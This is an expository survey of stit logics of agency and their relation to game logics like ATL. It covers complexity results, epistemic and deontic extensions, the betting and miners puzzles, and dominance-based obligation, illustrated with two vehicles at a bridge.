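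The first half of the proof that the translation works turns any game model into a stit model. We unfold the states into a tree, with a separate moment for each route to a state, and replace each act with the set of histories it leaves open. If ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is true at a state, C has a joint act after which φ is true in every possible next state. The histories through those states form one of C's choices, and on each of them C sees to it that φ′ is true next, so ◇[C]Xφ′ is true at the corresponding moment. The same reasoning works in reverse.

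The second half goes through the axioms of Coalition Logic to show that whatever is valid there is valid in stit after translation. Superadditivity holds because the agents' choices are independent. N-maximality holds because the choices of all the agents together leave only one next moment, so if φ′ is true next on some history, the whole group sees to it there. So a formula of Coalition Logic has a model if and only if its translation has one.

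*Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (Broersen, Herzig and Troquard 2006) extends the result to ATL. It replaces ◇[C] with a single operator, ◇ₛ[C], where ◇ₛ[C]φ means that C has a strategy that admits only histories on which φ is true. Horty had proposed combining "possibly" and "sees to" in one operator because a history does not determine which strategy an agent is following. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ then becomes ◇ₛ[C]Gφ′, and the other two forms of ability are translated the same way.

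One step needs more work than before, because an act in this version of ATL's models is a set of possible next states, and the sets for two acts of the same agent may overlap. Stit does not allow such overlap. The construction therefore copies each shared state, once for every combination of acts that leads to it. The new model satisfies the same ATL formulas as the old one, and every ATL strategy now corresponds to a stit strategy that admits the same histories.

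### What the vehicle did

The formula [a]X"no crash" means that a is now seeing to it that there is no crash next, which a does only on h3 and h4. No formula of Coalition Logic, ATL or ATL* is equivalent to this formula, because their formulas are true or false at a state, and all four histories start from the same state. We could not tell from a complete list of a's abilities at that state which one a used. These logics can therefore express that a could have ruled out a crash, but not that a failed to do so.

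Broersen and colleagues give this as one reason why they do not think stit can be translated into ATL. The other reason is that stit allows any nesting of temporal operators, which would require at least ATL*.

A defender of game logic can reply by recording the acts in the states. Suppose each state includes a basic sentence for what a has just done. Then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X("a has just waited" → "no crash") means that waiting rules out a crash, and the next state shows whether a waited. This seems to me a good reply for checking a single system whose acts are all known. But it needs a separate formula for each act, whereas [a]X"no crash" covers whatever a does, so it gives us no way to state general laws about agency, such as the stit axioms.

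The two families can share the same models. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, interpret stit in the models of ATL, except that a joint act may have several possible next states. They evaluate formulas on a *trace*, an endless sequence of states with the joint act that leads from each to the next. [C]φ is true on a trace if φ is true on every trace that begins in the same state with the same acts by C. A designer could therefore use one model of the bridge for both kinds of question.

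Other logics mix the two languages. *CTL.STIT* (Broersen, 2010) enriches ATL with stit operators to express properties that matter in verification. *Reasoning about Choice* (van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge) uses a simpler language with operators for "some choice" and "every choice".

### The computational price

Model checking starts from a given model, whereas in *satisfiability* checking we check whether a formula is true in at least one model. This is also how we test validity, since a formula is valid exactly if its negation is not satisfiable.

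The table uses the standard classes of difficulty, of which polynomial time is the easiest. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME problems can be solved in exponential time, and NEXPTIME problems can be solved in exponential time by a machine that can guess a solution and then only has to verify it. 2EXPTIME problems can be solved in doubly exponential time. For an input of length 10, the exponential 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while the double exponential, 2 to the power 2¹⁰, has 309 digits. A "complete" problem is as hard as any problem in its class.

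| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual stit, without time | polynomial time | NEXPTIME-complete with two or more agents |
| Group stit, without time | polynomial time | undecidable with three or more agents |
| Temporal stit, individuals only | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Temporal stit with groups | PSPACE-complete | undecidable with three or more agents |
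| Coalition Logic | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | decidable, but beyond any fixed stack of exponentials | undecidable |

Balbiani and colleagues proved the satisfiability result for individual stit and showed that the problem is only NP-complete with a single agent, like satisfiability in propositional logic. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved that group stit is undecidable. Boudou and Lorini extended this result to temporal stit and found the exact complexity for individuals. Pauly determined the complexity of satisfiability for Coalition Logic, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman that of model checking for ATL and ATL*, and Sven Schewe that of satisfiability for ATL* in 2008. Mogavero and colleagues proved the results for Strategy Logic.

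The temporal part of Boudou and Lorini's logic is CTL*, a standard logic of branching time without agents. Satisfiability for CTL* is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding individual agents does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. Their algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that represent models of the formula, then tests whether the automaton accepts any tree.

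The model-checking entries for stit follow from the truth conditions. Without time, the algorithm only has to check the histories in a coalition's choice. With time, whether [C]φ is true depends on the current state and C's current acts. The algorithm can therefore evaluate the innermost stit formulas first, record the results for each state and joint act, and treat them as basic sentences in later rounds. Each round is an ordinary temporal model-checking problem that can be solved in polynomial memory.

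So the undecidable logic takes little computation to use once a model exists. Model checking is even easier for temporal stit than for ATL*, because the algorithm only examines choices already made on a trace, whereas for ATL* it must search for a strategy.

All the model-checking entries assume that the model lists every state and joint act. Ten vehicles that can each go or wait have 1,024 joint acts in a single state. Designers often write a short program that generates the model instead, and complexity must then be measured against the program's length. Boudou and Lorini report that model checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete for one such description language. *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga, treats the two measures separately for this reason.

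### Why three agents are too many

We can prove that a problem is undecidable by showing that an algorithm for it would also solve a problem known to have no algorithm. One such problem is tiling. We are given finitely many kinds of square tile with coloured edges, with unlimited copies of each, and must decide whether they can cover a floor that extends forever to the right and upwards. We may not rotate the tiles, and touching edges must have the same colour. Robert Berger showed in 1966 that no algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles.

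For any set of tiles, we can write a group stit formula about three agents, a, b and c, that is satisfiable exactly if the tiles cover the floor:

1. Let each choice of a stand for a column and each choice of c for a row, so that together they pick out a square. For each kind of tile, a basic sentence means "this square has a tile of this kind". The formula requires exactly one of these sentences to be true on each history. It also requires that their truth depend only on what a and c choose. For a tile sentence t, this condition is □(t → [a, c]t).
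2. To compare a square with its right-hand neighbour, we need a second column in view. Let b's choices stand for columns as well, with further tile sentences for the square in b's column and c's row. A sentence n means "b's column is next to a's". The formula requires that, whatever a and c choose, b have a choice that makes n true, which is □¬[a, c]¬n. Where n is true, the touching edges must match.
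3. The formula also requires each of b's columns to have a copy among a's columns, with the same tile in every row. We can then go from a column of a's to its neighbour among b's, from there to the copy among a's, and so on without end.
4. A separate group of sentences treats b's choices as rows and does the same for upward neighbours.

If this formula is true in some model, we can read off an endless series of columns and another of rows, and the tiles where they cross cover the floor. Conversely, if the tiles can cover the floor, we can build a model of the formula from the covered floor, in which each agent has infinitely many choices. An algorithm for satisfiability would therefore solve the tiling problem, which no algorithm can do.

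The third agent is needed to compare neighbouring columns. With only a and c, we can hold the row fixed and move to another column, but then we no longer have access to the first. According to *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games* (2017), Gerbrandy found the same threshold in a related logic, where agents jointly set the values of variables. That logic is decidable for up to two agents and undecidable for more.

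Coalition Logic also has operators for every coalition, yet it is decidable. In its translation, each [C] comes directly between ◇ and X. A translated formula therefore cannot fix the choices of a and c, vary b's, and then fix the choices of a different pair at the same moment, as the tiling formula must.

### Ways to keep reasoning automatic

One response is to leave out the coalitions that cause the problem. Rong and Ding allow operators for individuals and for the group of all agents, but not for the pairs among three agents that the tiling formula requires. They prove decidability by *filtration*. A formula has finitely many parts, so merging the points in a model that agree on all the relevant parts gives a finite structure. The size of this structure has a known limit, and an algorithm can search all the structures up to that limit. With only two vehicles, as at the bridge, every non-empty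 coalition is an individual or the whole group, so full group stit is also decidable in that case.

Filtration works here even though the logic also covers obligations and time. Its models may count only some of the paths through a tree as histories. Ciuni and Lorini relate such models to several others in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*. Boudou and Lorini's result covers trees in which every path counts as a history, but it does not cover the operator for the whole group. Van Berkel credits Murakami (2005) with proving that Horty's logic of obligations based on dominance is complete and decidable.

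Another response is to design proof rules that a computer can apply backwards. To test □p → [a]p, we assume it is false on some history h. Then □p is true on h, but a's choice contains a history h′ where p is false. Since □p requires p to be true on h′, the assumption is contradictory and the formula is valid. If no contradiction appears and no rule is left to apply, the histories introduced by the rules form a countermodel.

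Such a search may go on forever, because with several agents, independence requires a new history for each combination of choices, and each new history can create further requirements. Tim Lyon and Kees van Berkel gave calculi for individual stit in *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) and proved that the search terminates for a single agent. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), they extended the result to several agents and obligations by stopping the search when it starts to repeat itself.

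A third option is to use a general theorem prover and give up the guarantee of an answer. Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, embeds temporal stit in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Each stit sentence becomes a property of worlds, and [a]p becomes "every world in the same choice of a has the property p", so the prover needs no special rules for stit. Meder uses Isabelle's tools Sledgehammer, which looks for proofs, and Nitpick, which looks for countermodels, on the axioms of temporal stit and on laws from Horty's work.

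Either search can fail without showing whether the formula is valid. Nitpick looks for finite countermodels, but some formulas of group stit are satisfiable only in infinite models. For example, some sets of tiles can cover the floor only in a pattern that never repeats. The formula for such a set has no finite model, because a finite number of columns and rows would make the pattern repeat.

### Choosing a logic for a task

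A designer who already has a model of the vehicles can ignore the satisfiability column. Group stit is then practical even for many agents, and it is the natural choice for questions about what a vehicle or group of vehicles did. ATL is better suited to questions about what they can achieve over many rounds, and its model checking takes only polynomial time.

The choice is harder for someone who wants to test a list of requirements for consistency before any system exists. If the requirements are only about abilities, Coalition Logic or ATL is enough, and stit would add complexity without any benefit. A requirement such as "a must not leave it to b to prevent a crash" is about what a does, so it needs stit, but the operators for individuals may be enough. Full group stit is worth the added complexity only if the requirements involve comparing what different pairs or larger subgroups are doing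 at the same moment.

The table is not enough to settle this, because it gives worst cases and the formulas that designers write may be far easier. Boudou and Lorini point out that researchers know much less about the computational properties of stit than about those of the game logics, so it is unclear how useful stit is in applications. A good test would be to take the requirements for a real system, count how many refer to actual choices, and compare running times for the same requirements in stit and in a game logic with recorded acts. If nearly all of the requirements can be stated without referring to actual choices, or if recording acts is just as fast, there is little practical reason to use stit.

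## What the agent knows when it chooses

In stit theory and ATL, an agent is able to bring about a result if it has some way to secure it, even if it does not know which of its choices would do so. Suppose agent a stands at a locked door with a keypad. The code is a single digit that someone set earlier, and a has one try. One of a's ten choices opens the door, so ◇[a]"the door opens" is true. But a does not know the code, so it seems wrong to say that a can open the door in the everyday sense of "can".

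### Knowing that one can and knowing how

To represent a's ignorance, we need ten moments, m0 to m9, one for each possible code. *Epistemic stit* adds a relation for each agent that links two moment-history pairs when the agent cannot tell them apart. The formula K_a p, read "a knows that p", is true at m/h if p is true at every pair linked to m/h by a's relation. The relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so K_a obeys the S5 axioms. These imply that whatever a knows is true and that a always knows whether it knows something.

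There are two ways to combine knowledge with ability, and they give different results at the door.

- K_a◇[a]p: a knows that it has some choice that guarantees p. This is true, since one digit opens the door at each of the ten moments.
- ◇K_a[a]p: a has a choice by which it would *knowingly* see to p. This is false. If a presses 3 and the code is 3, the door opens, but a cannot tell this case from pressing 3 when the code is 4.

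The second formula expresses ability with knowledge only if a can tell its own choices apart. Suppose the relation links whole moments, so that a cannot distinguish any two histories through the same moment. If a learns that the code is 3, only m3 remains possible, but pressing 3 at m3 is still linked to pressing 5 at m3, which leaves the door shut. So ◇K_a[a]p is false even though a knows the code. K_a◇[a]p is true whether or not a knows the code, so neither formula separates the two cases.

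### Kinds of act

*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) responds by adding *action types* to the models. A type is a kind of act, such as opening a window, and a token is a single performance of it, such as opening a particular window at eight on Monday morning. The choices in stit theory are tokens, because each is a set of histories through one moment. Labelling them with types lets us treat pressing 3 at m3 and pressing 3 at m4 as two tokens of one type.

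A new operator, [a kstit]p, is true at m/h if the type of act that a performs there guarantees p at every moment that a cannot tell from m. In this sense, an agent can see to it that the door opens if it knows the code, but not otherwise. Moments that a cannot tell apart must also offer it the same types of act, since otherwise a could distinguish them by checking its options.

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) object that this makes the models needlessly restrictive. Because the relation links whole moments, K_a p → □p is valid, so a can know only what is settled. In this sense of "know", a never knows which digit it is pressing. They also point out that the language cannot refer to types, so no formula can express the condition that indistinguishable moments offer the same types.

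Their alternative keeps the relation between moment-history pairs and imposes two conditions on it.

- Agent a cannot tell apart two histories in the same choice. The matching axiom is K_a p → [a]p, so a knows no more than its own act guarantees. In particular, it cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment.
- If a cannot tell some history through m from some history through m′, then every history through m has a counterpart through m′ that a cannot tell from it. The axiom is ◇K_a p → K_a◇p, so a knows that whatever it could knowingly do is possible.

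At the door, pressing 3 is now linked to pressing 3 at the other moments but not to pressing 5. The formula ◇K_a[a]p is then true exactly when a knows the code.

Ramírez Abarca describes how to convert a model with types into one without them. We link two moment-history pairs if agent a cannot tell their moments apart and performs the same type of act at both, and [a kstit]p then becomes K_a p. This removes types from the logic, but someone still has to decide which choices at different moments are indistinguishable. For a machine, the obvious way is to group choices that result from the same command, so commands effectively serve as types.

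### Uniform strategies

An ATL strategy can assign "press 3" to the state where the code is 3 and "press 4" to the state where it is 4, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X"the door is open" is true in all ten states. Game logics for agents with incomplete information therefore allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same act in states the agent cannot tell apart.

For agent a to be able to open the door in the sense that requires knowledge, a single uniform strategy must succeed from every state that a cannot tell from the actual one. "Always press 3" is uniform, but it fails this requirement because it opens the door only if the code is 3. If a has only one try, no uniform strategy meets the requirement.

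Suppose instead that a can try as often as it likes and that the keypad looks the same after a wrong digit. If a follows a uniform strategy that depends only on the current state, it presses the same digit every time. If the strategy can also depend on the number of tries so far, a can press 0, then 1, and so on, and open the door by the tenth try. Unlike an agent with full information, a needs memory to succeed.

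Uniform strategies also explain how simultaneous choice differs from choosing in turn. When b decides first at the bridge, a's strategy of doing the opposite is uniform only if a can see what b decided. Otherwise, a can force only what it could if both vehicles chose at once.

### Three bets on a coin

Ignorance also makes obligation harder to model. In Horty's theory, one choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in at least one case. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. When there are finitely many choices, O_a p ("a ought to see to it that p") is true if all of a's optimal choices guarantee p.

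Horty devised three puzzles about combining this operator with knowledge. Someone has placed a coin on a table and hidden it from agent a, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 and an incorrect one pays 0. The puzzles differ only in the payoff for refraining.

| | Refraining pays | What a ought to do by the definition | Does a know this? | Intuitive verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
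| **Puzzle 1** | 5 | gamble | yes | a has no obligation to gamble |
| **Puzzle 2** | 10 | make the correct bet or refrain | yes | a ought to refrain |
| **Puzzle 3** | 0 | win | yes | a has no obligation to win |

In the first puzzle, the optimal choice is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads, and on tails if it shows tails. Both choices are gambles, so agent a can work out that it ought to gamble. But a bet may leave it with nothing, while refraining guarantees 5.

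In the second puzzle, the correct bet and refraining both pay 10, so both are optimal and a has no obligation to refrain. But it seems that a ought to refrain, because refraining carries no risk and is the only one of the two options that a can identify.

In the third puzzle, only the correct bet is optimal, so a knows that it ought to win but has no way to win knowingly. This violates one version of "ought implies can", K_a O_a p → ◇K_a[a]p. The problem comes from simply adding K_a to Horty's original ought, not from action types, which Horty introduced to solve it.

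His solution is to rank types of act. One type is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every moment that a cannot rule out. Betting on heads pays 10 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, and betting on tails pays the reverse. The verdicts now match intuition:

- In puzzle 1, refraining pays 5 in both cases. No type dominates another, so all three are optimal and a has no obligation to gamble.
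- In puzzle 2, refraining pays 10 in both cases and dominates both bets, so a ought to refrain.
- In puzzle 3, refraining pays 0 in both cases and both bets dominate it. So a ought to gamble, but it has no obligation to win, because neither bet guarantees a win.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca reach the same verdicts without types by distinguishing two oughts. The *objective* ought is Horty's original operator, O_a. The *subjective* ought, S_a, depends on how choices compare across all the moments that agent a cannot tell apart. One choice is subjectively at least as good as another if it and its counterparts are at least as good at each of these moments. S_a p is true if p is true on every history in the subjectively optimal choices and their counterparts.

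On this view, Horty's original theory is correct as an account of objective rather than subjective obligation. In the first puzzle, agent a knows that it objectively ought to gamble, since someone who could see the coin would bet, but it has no subjective obligation to do so.

The two oughts obey different laws. If a objectively ought to see to p, then a is able to see to p, but it may not know how to do so or even that it has the obligation. For the subjective ought, both of the following are valid:

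- S_a p → ◇K_a[a]p: whatever a subjectively ought to do, it can do knowingly.
- S_a p → K_a□S_a p: a knows its subjective obligations before it acts.

Ramírez Abarca also improves on Horty's ranking of types in one respect. Suppose two players, a and one other, each place a coin heads up or tails up at the same time. The house pays 10 if both show heads, 5 if only a's does, 9 if only the other player's does, and 4 if neither does. Heads is better for a whatever the other player does, since 10 beats 9 and 5 beats 4. But Horty's ranking compares every outcome of heads with every outcome of tails, and 5 is less than 9, so it ranks neither type above the other. Ramírez Abarca's version of the subjective ranking compares the acts separately for each choice by the other player, so heads ranks higher.

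Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other, but they never conflict. Among finitely many choices, at least one is objectively optimal. If another choice is subjectively better than that one, it is at least as good at every moment agent a cannot rule out, including the actual one, so it is objectively optimal too. Repeating this step leads to a choice that is optimal in both senses. If agent a objectively ought to see to p and subjectively ought to see to ¬p, this choice would have to guarantee both p and ¬p, which is impossible.

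This consistency has a drawback, as the *miners puzzle* shows. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuer does not know which. Flood water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine.

As Ramírez Abarca notes, this is the first betting puzzle with 9 in place of 5. The rescuer objectively ought to block the shaft where the miners are, so she knows that she objectively ought to block a shaft. She has no subjective obligation to do so. Most people would go further and tell her to block neither, but the subjective ought cannot support this advice, because it would then conflict with the objective ought. Dominance does not rank nine certain survivors above a gamble on ten or none. A theory can recommend blocking neither only if it takes into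 account how likely the outcomes are.

### Acting on beliefs

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds probabilities that represent each agent's beliefs. The expected value of a choice is the probability-weighted average value of the histories that the agent considers possible when it makes that choice. In a third sense of ought, the *doxastic* (belief-based) ought, an agent ought to bring about a result if every choice with the highest expected value guarantees that result.

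They illustrate it with a case based on the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient has just had a full meal, but because of a mistake in the chart, the anaesthetist believes that his stomach is empty. The outcomes have these values:

| | Patient has not eaten | Patient has eaten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Give the anaesthetic** | 1 | −1 |
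| **Withhold it** | 0 | 0 |

Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, but she does not know this. Subjectively, she has no obligation either way, since neither act dominates the other. If she assigns probability p to the patient's stomach being empty, giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is more than 0 when p is above one half. The chart makes an empty stomach very likely, so she has a doxastic obligation to give the anaesthetic, and she knows this. She causes the patient's death, but she has an excuse.

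The logic can also express what she would have believed if she had learned more. The formula B_a(p | q) means that agent a would be certain of p given q. If she had learned that the patient had eaten, she would have been certain that the anaesthetic would kill him. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probability as basic so that an agent can learn something to which she gave probability zero. The usual definition would require dividing by that probability.

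How well a belief excuses an agent's choice depends on how well supported the belief is. Suppose b has already decided at the bridge, a cannot see b's decision, and we use a's payoffs as the values. If a assigns probability q to b having gone, going is worth 3(1 − q) and waiting is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so a ought to go if q is below one half. At q = 0.1, going is worth 2.7 and waiting 1.1, so a ought to go even if it has no evidence for that probability. The anaesthetist had a chart, but the formal model contains only her probabilities, not her reasons for them. The designer of a vehicle would need to check separately that the vehicle's probabilities match how other vehicles behave.

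### Simulating acts before choosing

The miners puzzle is also the main example in *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026), which introduces Deontic Action Model Logic. This logic comes from a different tradition, *dynamic epistemic logic*, which describes how events change what agents know. The new logic's models consist of possible worlds without a tree of histories, and each world has a number for how desirable it is. An *action model* lists the acts available to one agent at a decision point and gives a precondition for each.

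We simulate an act by keeping only the worlds that meet its precondition. The act's expected value is the average desirability of the remaining worlds that the agent considers possible, all treated as equally likely.

The miners puzzle has six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft (A or B) and a number of survivors (10, 0 or 9).

- Blocking A keeps "A, 10" and "B, 0", with an average of 5.
- Blocking B keeps "A, 0" and "B, 10", also with an average of 5.
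- Blocking neither keeps "A, 9" and "B, 9", with an average of 9.

So the rescuer ought to block neither. In general, O_i(α | φ) is true if agent i can perform α, φ is true after α, and no other available act has a higher expected value. Cignarale reads φ as a condition on the obligation, but the act has to make φ true or leave it true, which Hansson's O(p | q) does not require of q.

The assumption of equal likelihood is a serious limit. If the rescuer's evidence makes it 95 per cent likely that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A saves 9.5 miners on average, which is better than 9. The logic cannot express probabilities, although a modeller could imitate them by including several copies of the likelier worlds. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

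Another difference from stit is that when several acts tie for the highest expected value, each is obligatory, even if the agent can perform only one. In the third betting puzzle, agent a would have one obligation to bet on heads and another to bet on tails. With the subjective ought, a only has to bet on one or the other, which is easier to obey.

Cignarale's second example concerns a duty to inform. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first works almost always, but not at all if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40 per cent of the time either way. Without further information, Alice assigns an expected value of 50 to the first drug and 40 to the second, so she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If Bethany tells her, the expected value of the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second.

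According to Cignarale, Bethany therefore ought to tell Alice, but the logic supports this less well than it seems to. Telling Alice and keeping silent both leave open which drug Alice will give, so by the definition each has an expected value of 20 for Bethany. Silence fails to satisfy the formula only because the formula also requires that Alice end up knowing about the allergy. A better account would let Bethany predict that Alice will choose the drug that looks best to Alice, so that telling her has an expected value of 40 and silence 0.

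Cignarale also claims a sound and complete set of axioms, but the printed axiom for negation is not valid. Under this axiom, O_i(α | ¬φ) is true whenever α is possible but O_i(α | φ) is false. In the miners puzzle, blocking A is possible but is not the best act, so O_i(block A | φ) is false for every φ. The axiom therefore implies that the rescuer ought to block A with ¬φ true afterwards, which contradicts the result above. Adding the requirement that α have the highest expected value repairs the axiom, and the completeness proof depends on the corrected version.

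### Grades of guilty mind

Criminal liability often depends on what a defendant knew as well as what they did. The mental side of a crime is called *mens rea*, "guilty mind". *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) treats the relation between action, knowledge and obligation as central to responsibility. In 2011, Broersen had used epistemic stit to separate modes of mens rea by the kind of obligation an agent violates. Agent a violates an obligation not to see to some harm if [a]"harm" holds, whatever a knew, which corresponds to strict liability. Agent a violates an obligation not to see to it *knowingly* only if K_a[a]"harm" holds.

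Ramírez Abarca builds on Broersen's three categories of responsibility. An agent is *causally* responsible for what it brings about, *informationally* responsible if it does so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it also does so intentionally. In Davidson's example, the person who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar is only causally responsible. If she knows that the burglar will notice but just wants to read, she is informationally responsible as well. If she wants to scare him off, she is responsible in all three ways.

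Recklessness lies between acting unknowingly and acting knowingly. A simple way to express it is that a knows it is not ensuring safety although it could knowingly have done so:

K_a¬[a]"no crash" ∧ ◇K_a[a]"no crash".

When both vehicles go and crash, neither alone has seen to the crash, so neither has knowingly seen to it. But the formula is true of both vehicles, and it is also true of a on h2, where a goes, b waits and there is no crash. This seems right, because a had the same knowledge and made the same choice on both histories, which differ only in b's choice.

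The formula is too broad as a legal test, however. If the model includes even one history on which a's brakes fail, the formula counts any driving as reckless whenever a could have stayed parked. Courts ask whether a risk was substantial and whether there was a good reason to take it, which requires probabilities and values. To cover negligence, the model must also include obligations to acquire knowledge, because a negligent agent does not know of the risk but should have found out about it.

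## Whether obligations follow from values

Horty computes obligations from how good the outcomes are, whereas Rong and Ding simply mark some acts as allowed. Deontic logicians disagree about which is the better starting point. Starting from values is attractive because values explain the obligations. If agent a ought to wait, something about waiting should make it better than going, and a theory that only lists the allowed acts leaves this out.

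### What is best and what to do

Horty gives each history a number for its overall value, which stays the same at every moment and for every agent. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true at m/h if p is true on all the best histories through m. This is standard deontic logic with the best histories as the ideal worlds.

Obligations can change while the values stay the same, because histories drop out as time passes. The course notes *Session 10* (2019) give the example of Anne, who ought to fly to her aunt and, if she doesn't go, ought to call her. At first, the best history is the one in which she flies. Once she has stayed at home, that history is no longer open, and in the best remaining history she calls. The example needs more than two levels of value, because if flying were worth 1 and everything else 0, calling would be no better than not calling.

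Op concerns what is good rather than what anyone should do. The philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm linked the two by proposing that an agent ought to do what it ought to be the case that the agent does. In stit theory, "a ought to see to it that p" is then written O[a]p.

The stit operator makes this proposal more plausible than it first looks. Suppose Albert wins a medal on the best history, but even his best performance may not be enough. Then it ought to be that he wins, but not that he *sees to it* that he wins, because he cannot guarantee a win. It ought to be that he sees to it that he performs his best. The analysis therefore distinguishes the claim that Albert deserves the medal from the claim that he had better train.

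Peter Geach objected that the analysis makes obligations spread from one person to another. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. If it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger, it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred, so whenever he has a duty to dance, she has one too. Horty replied that "Fred sees to it that they dance" does not imply "Ginger sees to it that they dance", or vice versa.

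In a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), Paul McNamara finds this reply odd. If Ginger is free to refuse, Fred cannot guarantee that they dance, so he never sees to it. In the model Horty uses against Geach, neither of them can see to it that they don't dance. A better example for Horty's purpose would be something each can do alone, such as asking the other to dance, since "Fred asks Ginger" and "Ginger asks Fred" are clearly not equivalent.

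### The gambling problem

Horty rejected the analysis for a different reason. Suppose agent a can either keep 5 dollars or gamble them on a coin toss, which would leave it with 10 dollars or nothing. Only money matters. Unlike in the betting puzzles of the previous section, nobody tosses the coin until a chooses.

On the best history, a gambles and wins, so it ought to be that a gambles. By the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, it follows that a ought to gamble. But a cannot make itself win, and gambling may leave it with nothing. Paul Bartha (2002), in another review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, notes that the conclusion follows whatever the odds of winning are.

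The bridge has the same structure. If we use a's payoffs as the values, h2 is the best history, so a ought to go. If we use b's payoffs, h3 is best, so b ought to go. If both vehicles followed this advice, they would crash. The mistake is to judge an act only by the best history it might lead to, which amounts to the best-case lift.

Changing the logic of "ought to be" might save the analysis. McNamara points out that Horty's operator obeys a disputed principle, that if something ought to be, then whatever is necessary for it ought to be too. This principle is behind Ross's paradox. Without it, we could accept that it ought to be that a wins and deny that it ought to be that a gambles. But we would then need a new account of Op, because on Horty's account a gambles on every best history, which is enough to make "a gambles" obligatory. The gambling problem therefore refutes the analysis combined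 with Horty's account of Op, but another combination might work.

### Ordering acts by dominance

In 1996, Horty proposed comparing the acts themselves by dominance, the order we used informally for the betting puzzles. To define it exactly, let V(h) be the value of history h, and let X ≤ Y mean that V(h) ≤ V(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y. A *state* for a is the set of histories left open by one choice from each of the other agents. At the bridge, a has two states, {h1, h3} if b goes and {h2, h4} if b waits. For choices K and K′ by a:

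- K ≼ K′ (K′ weakly dominates K) if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S.
- K ≺ K′ (K′ strongly dominates K) if K ≼ K′ but not K′ ≼ K.
- K is optimal if no choice strongly dominates it.
- O_a p, "a ought to see to it that p", is true if p is true on every history in every optimal choice.

In the gambling case, declining gives a value of 5, and gambling gives 10 on one history and 0 on another. Neither act dominates the other, so agent a has no obligation to gamble or to decline.

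The comparison goes state by state because, as we saw in the game where two players each place a coin, one act can be better whatever the other player does, even if its worst outcome is worse than the other act's best.

This reasoning is safe only if the cases do not depend on the act. In an example from *Session 10*, a student can study or slack, and we take "passes" and "fails" as the cases, with these values:

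| | Passes | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Studies** | 4 | 0 |
| **Slacks** | 6 | 2 |

Slacking is better in both columns, but studying makes passing more likely. If the chance of passing is 80 per cent with study and 10 per cent without it, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking 2.4. Horty avoids the mistake by using only the simultaneous choices of other agents as cases, which stit theory assumes are independent of a's choice.

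The definition also needs a change when there are infinitely many choices. Suppose that a may name any whole number and that the value of the history is that number. Every choice is worse than some other, so none is optimal, and the last clause makes everything obligatory, even contradictions. A version that van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, adapt from Horty does not assume that optimal choices exist. On this version, O_a p is true if, for every choice K that does not guarantee p, there is a choice K′ such that:

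- K′ strongly dominates K,
- K′ guarantees p, and
- every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees p.

With finitely many choices, this gives the same obligations as before. In the number game, agent a ought to name a number above 100, because 101 and all better choices satisfy this and all other choices are worse. By the same reasoning, a ought to name a number above 1,000, and so on. It can meet each of these obligations but not all of them together. No definition of "ought" can remove this difficulty, because the game has no best move.

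### What dominance leaves open at the bridge

Let the values be a's payoffs. We saw that waiting is better for a if b goes, and going is better if b waits, so neither act dominates and both are optimal. Going does not guarantee that there is no crash, so a is not obliged to see to it that there is none. It is obliged to see to only what both acts guarantee, such as that it goes or waits.

Both acts are still optimal if we lower a's payoff for a crash from 0 to −100, because going is still better when b waits. Dominance depends only on the order of the values, not on how far apart they are. Horty's theory therefore needs only a betterness order over histories, but it cannot treat a catastrophe differently from an inconvenience that has the same place in the order.

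Expected utility does depend on the size of the payoffs. Suppose b goes with probability 0.3. With the original payoffs, going is worth 2.1 on average and waiting 1.3, so a ought to go. If a crash is worth −100, going is worth −30 + 2.1 = −27.9 and waiting is still worth 1.3, so a ought to wait. Going then has the higher expected value only if the probability that b goes is below about 1.9 per cent.

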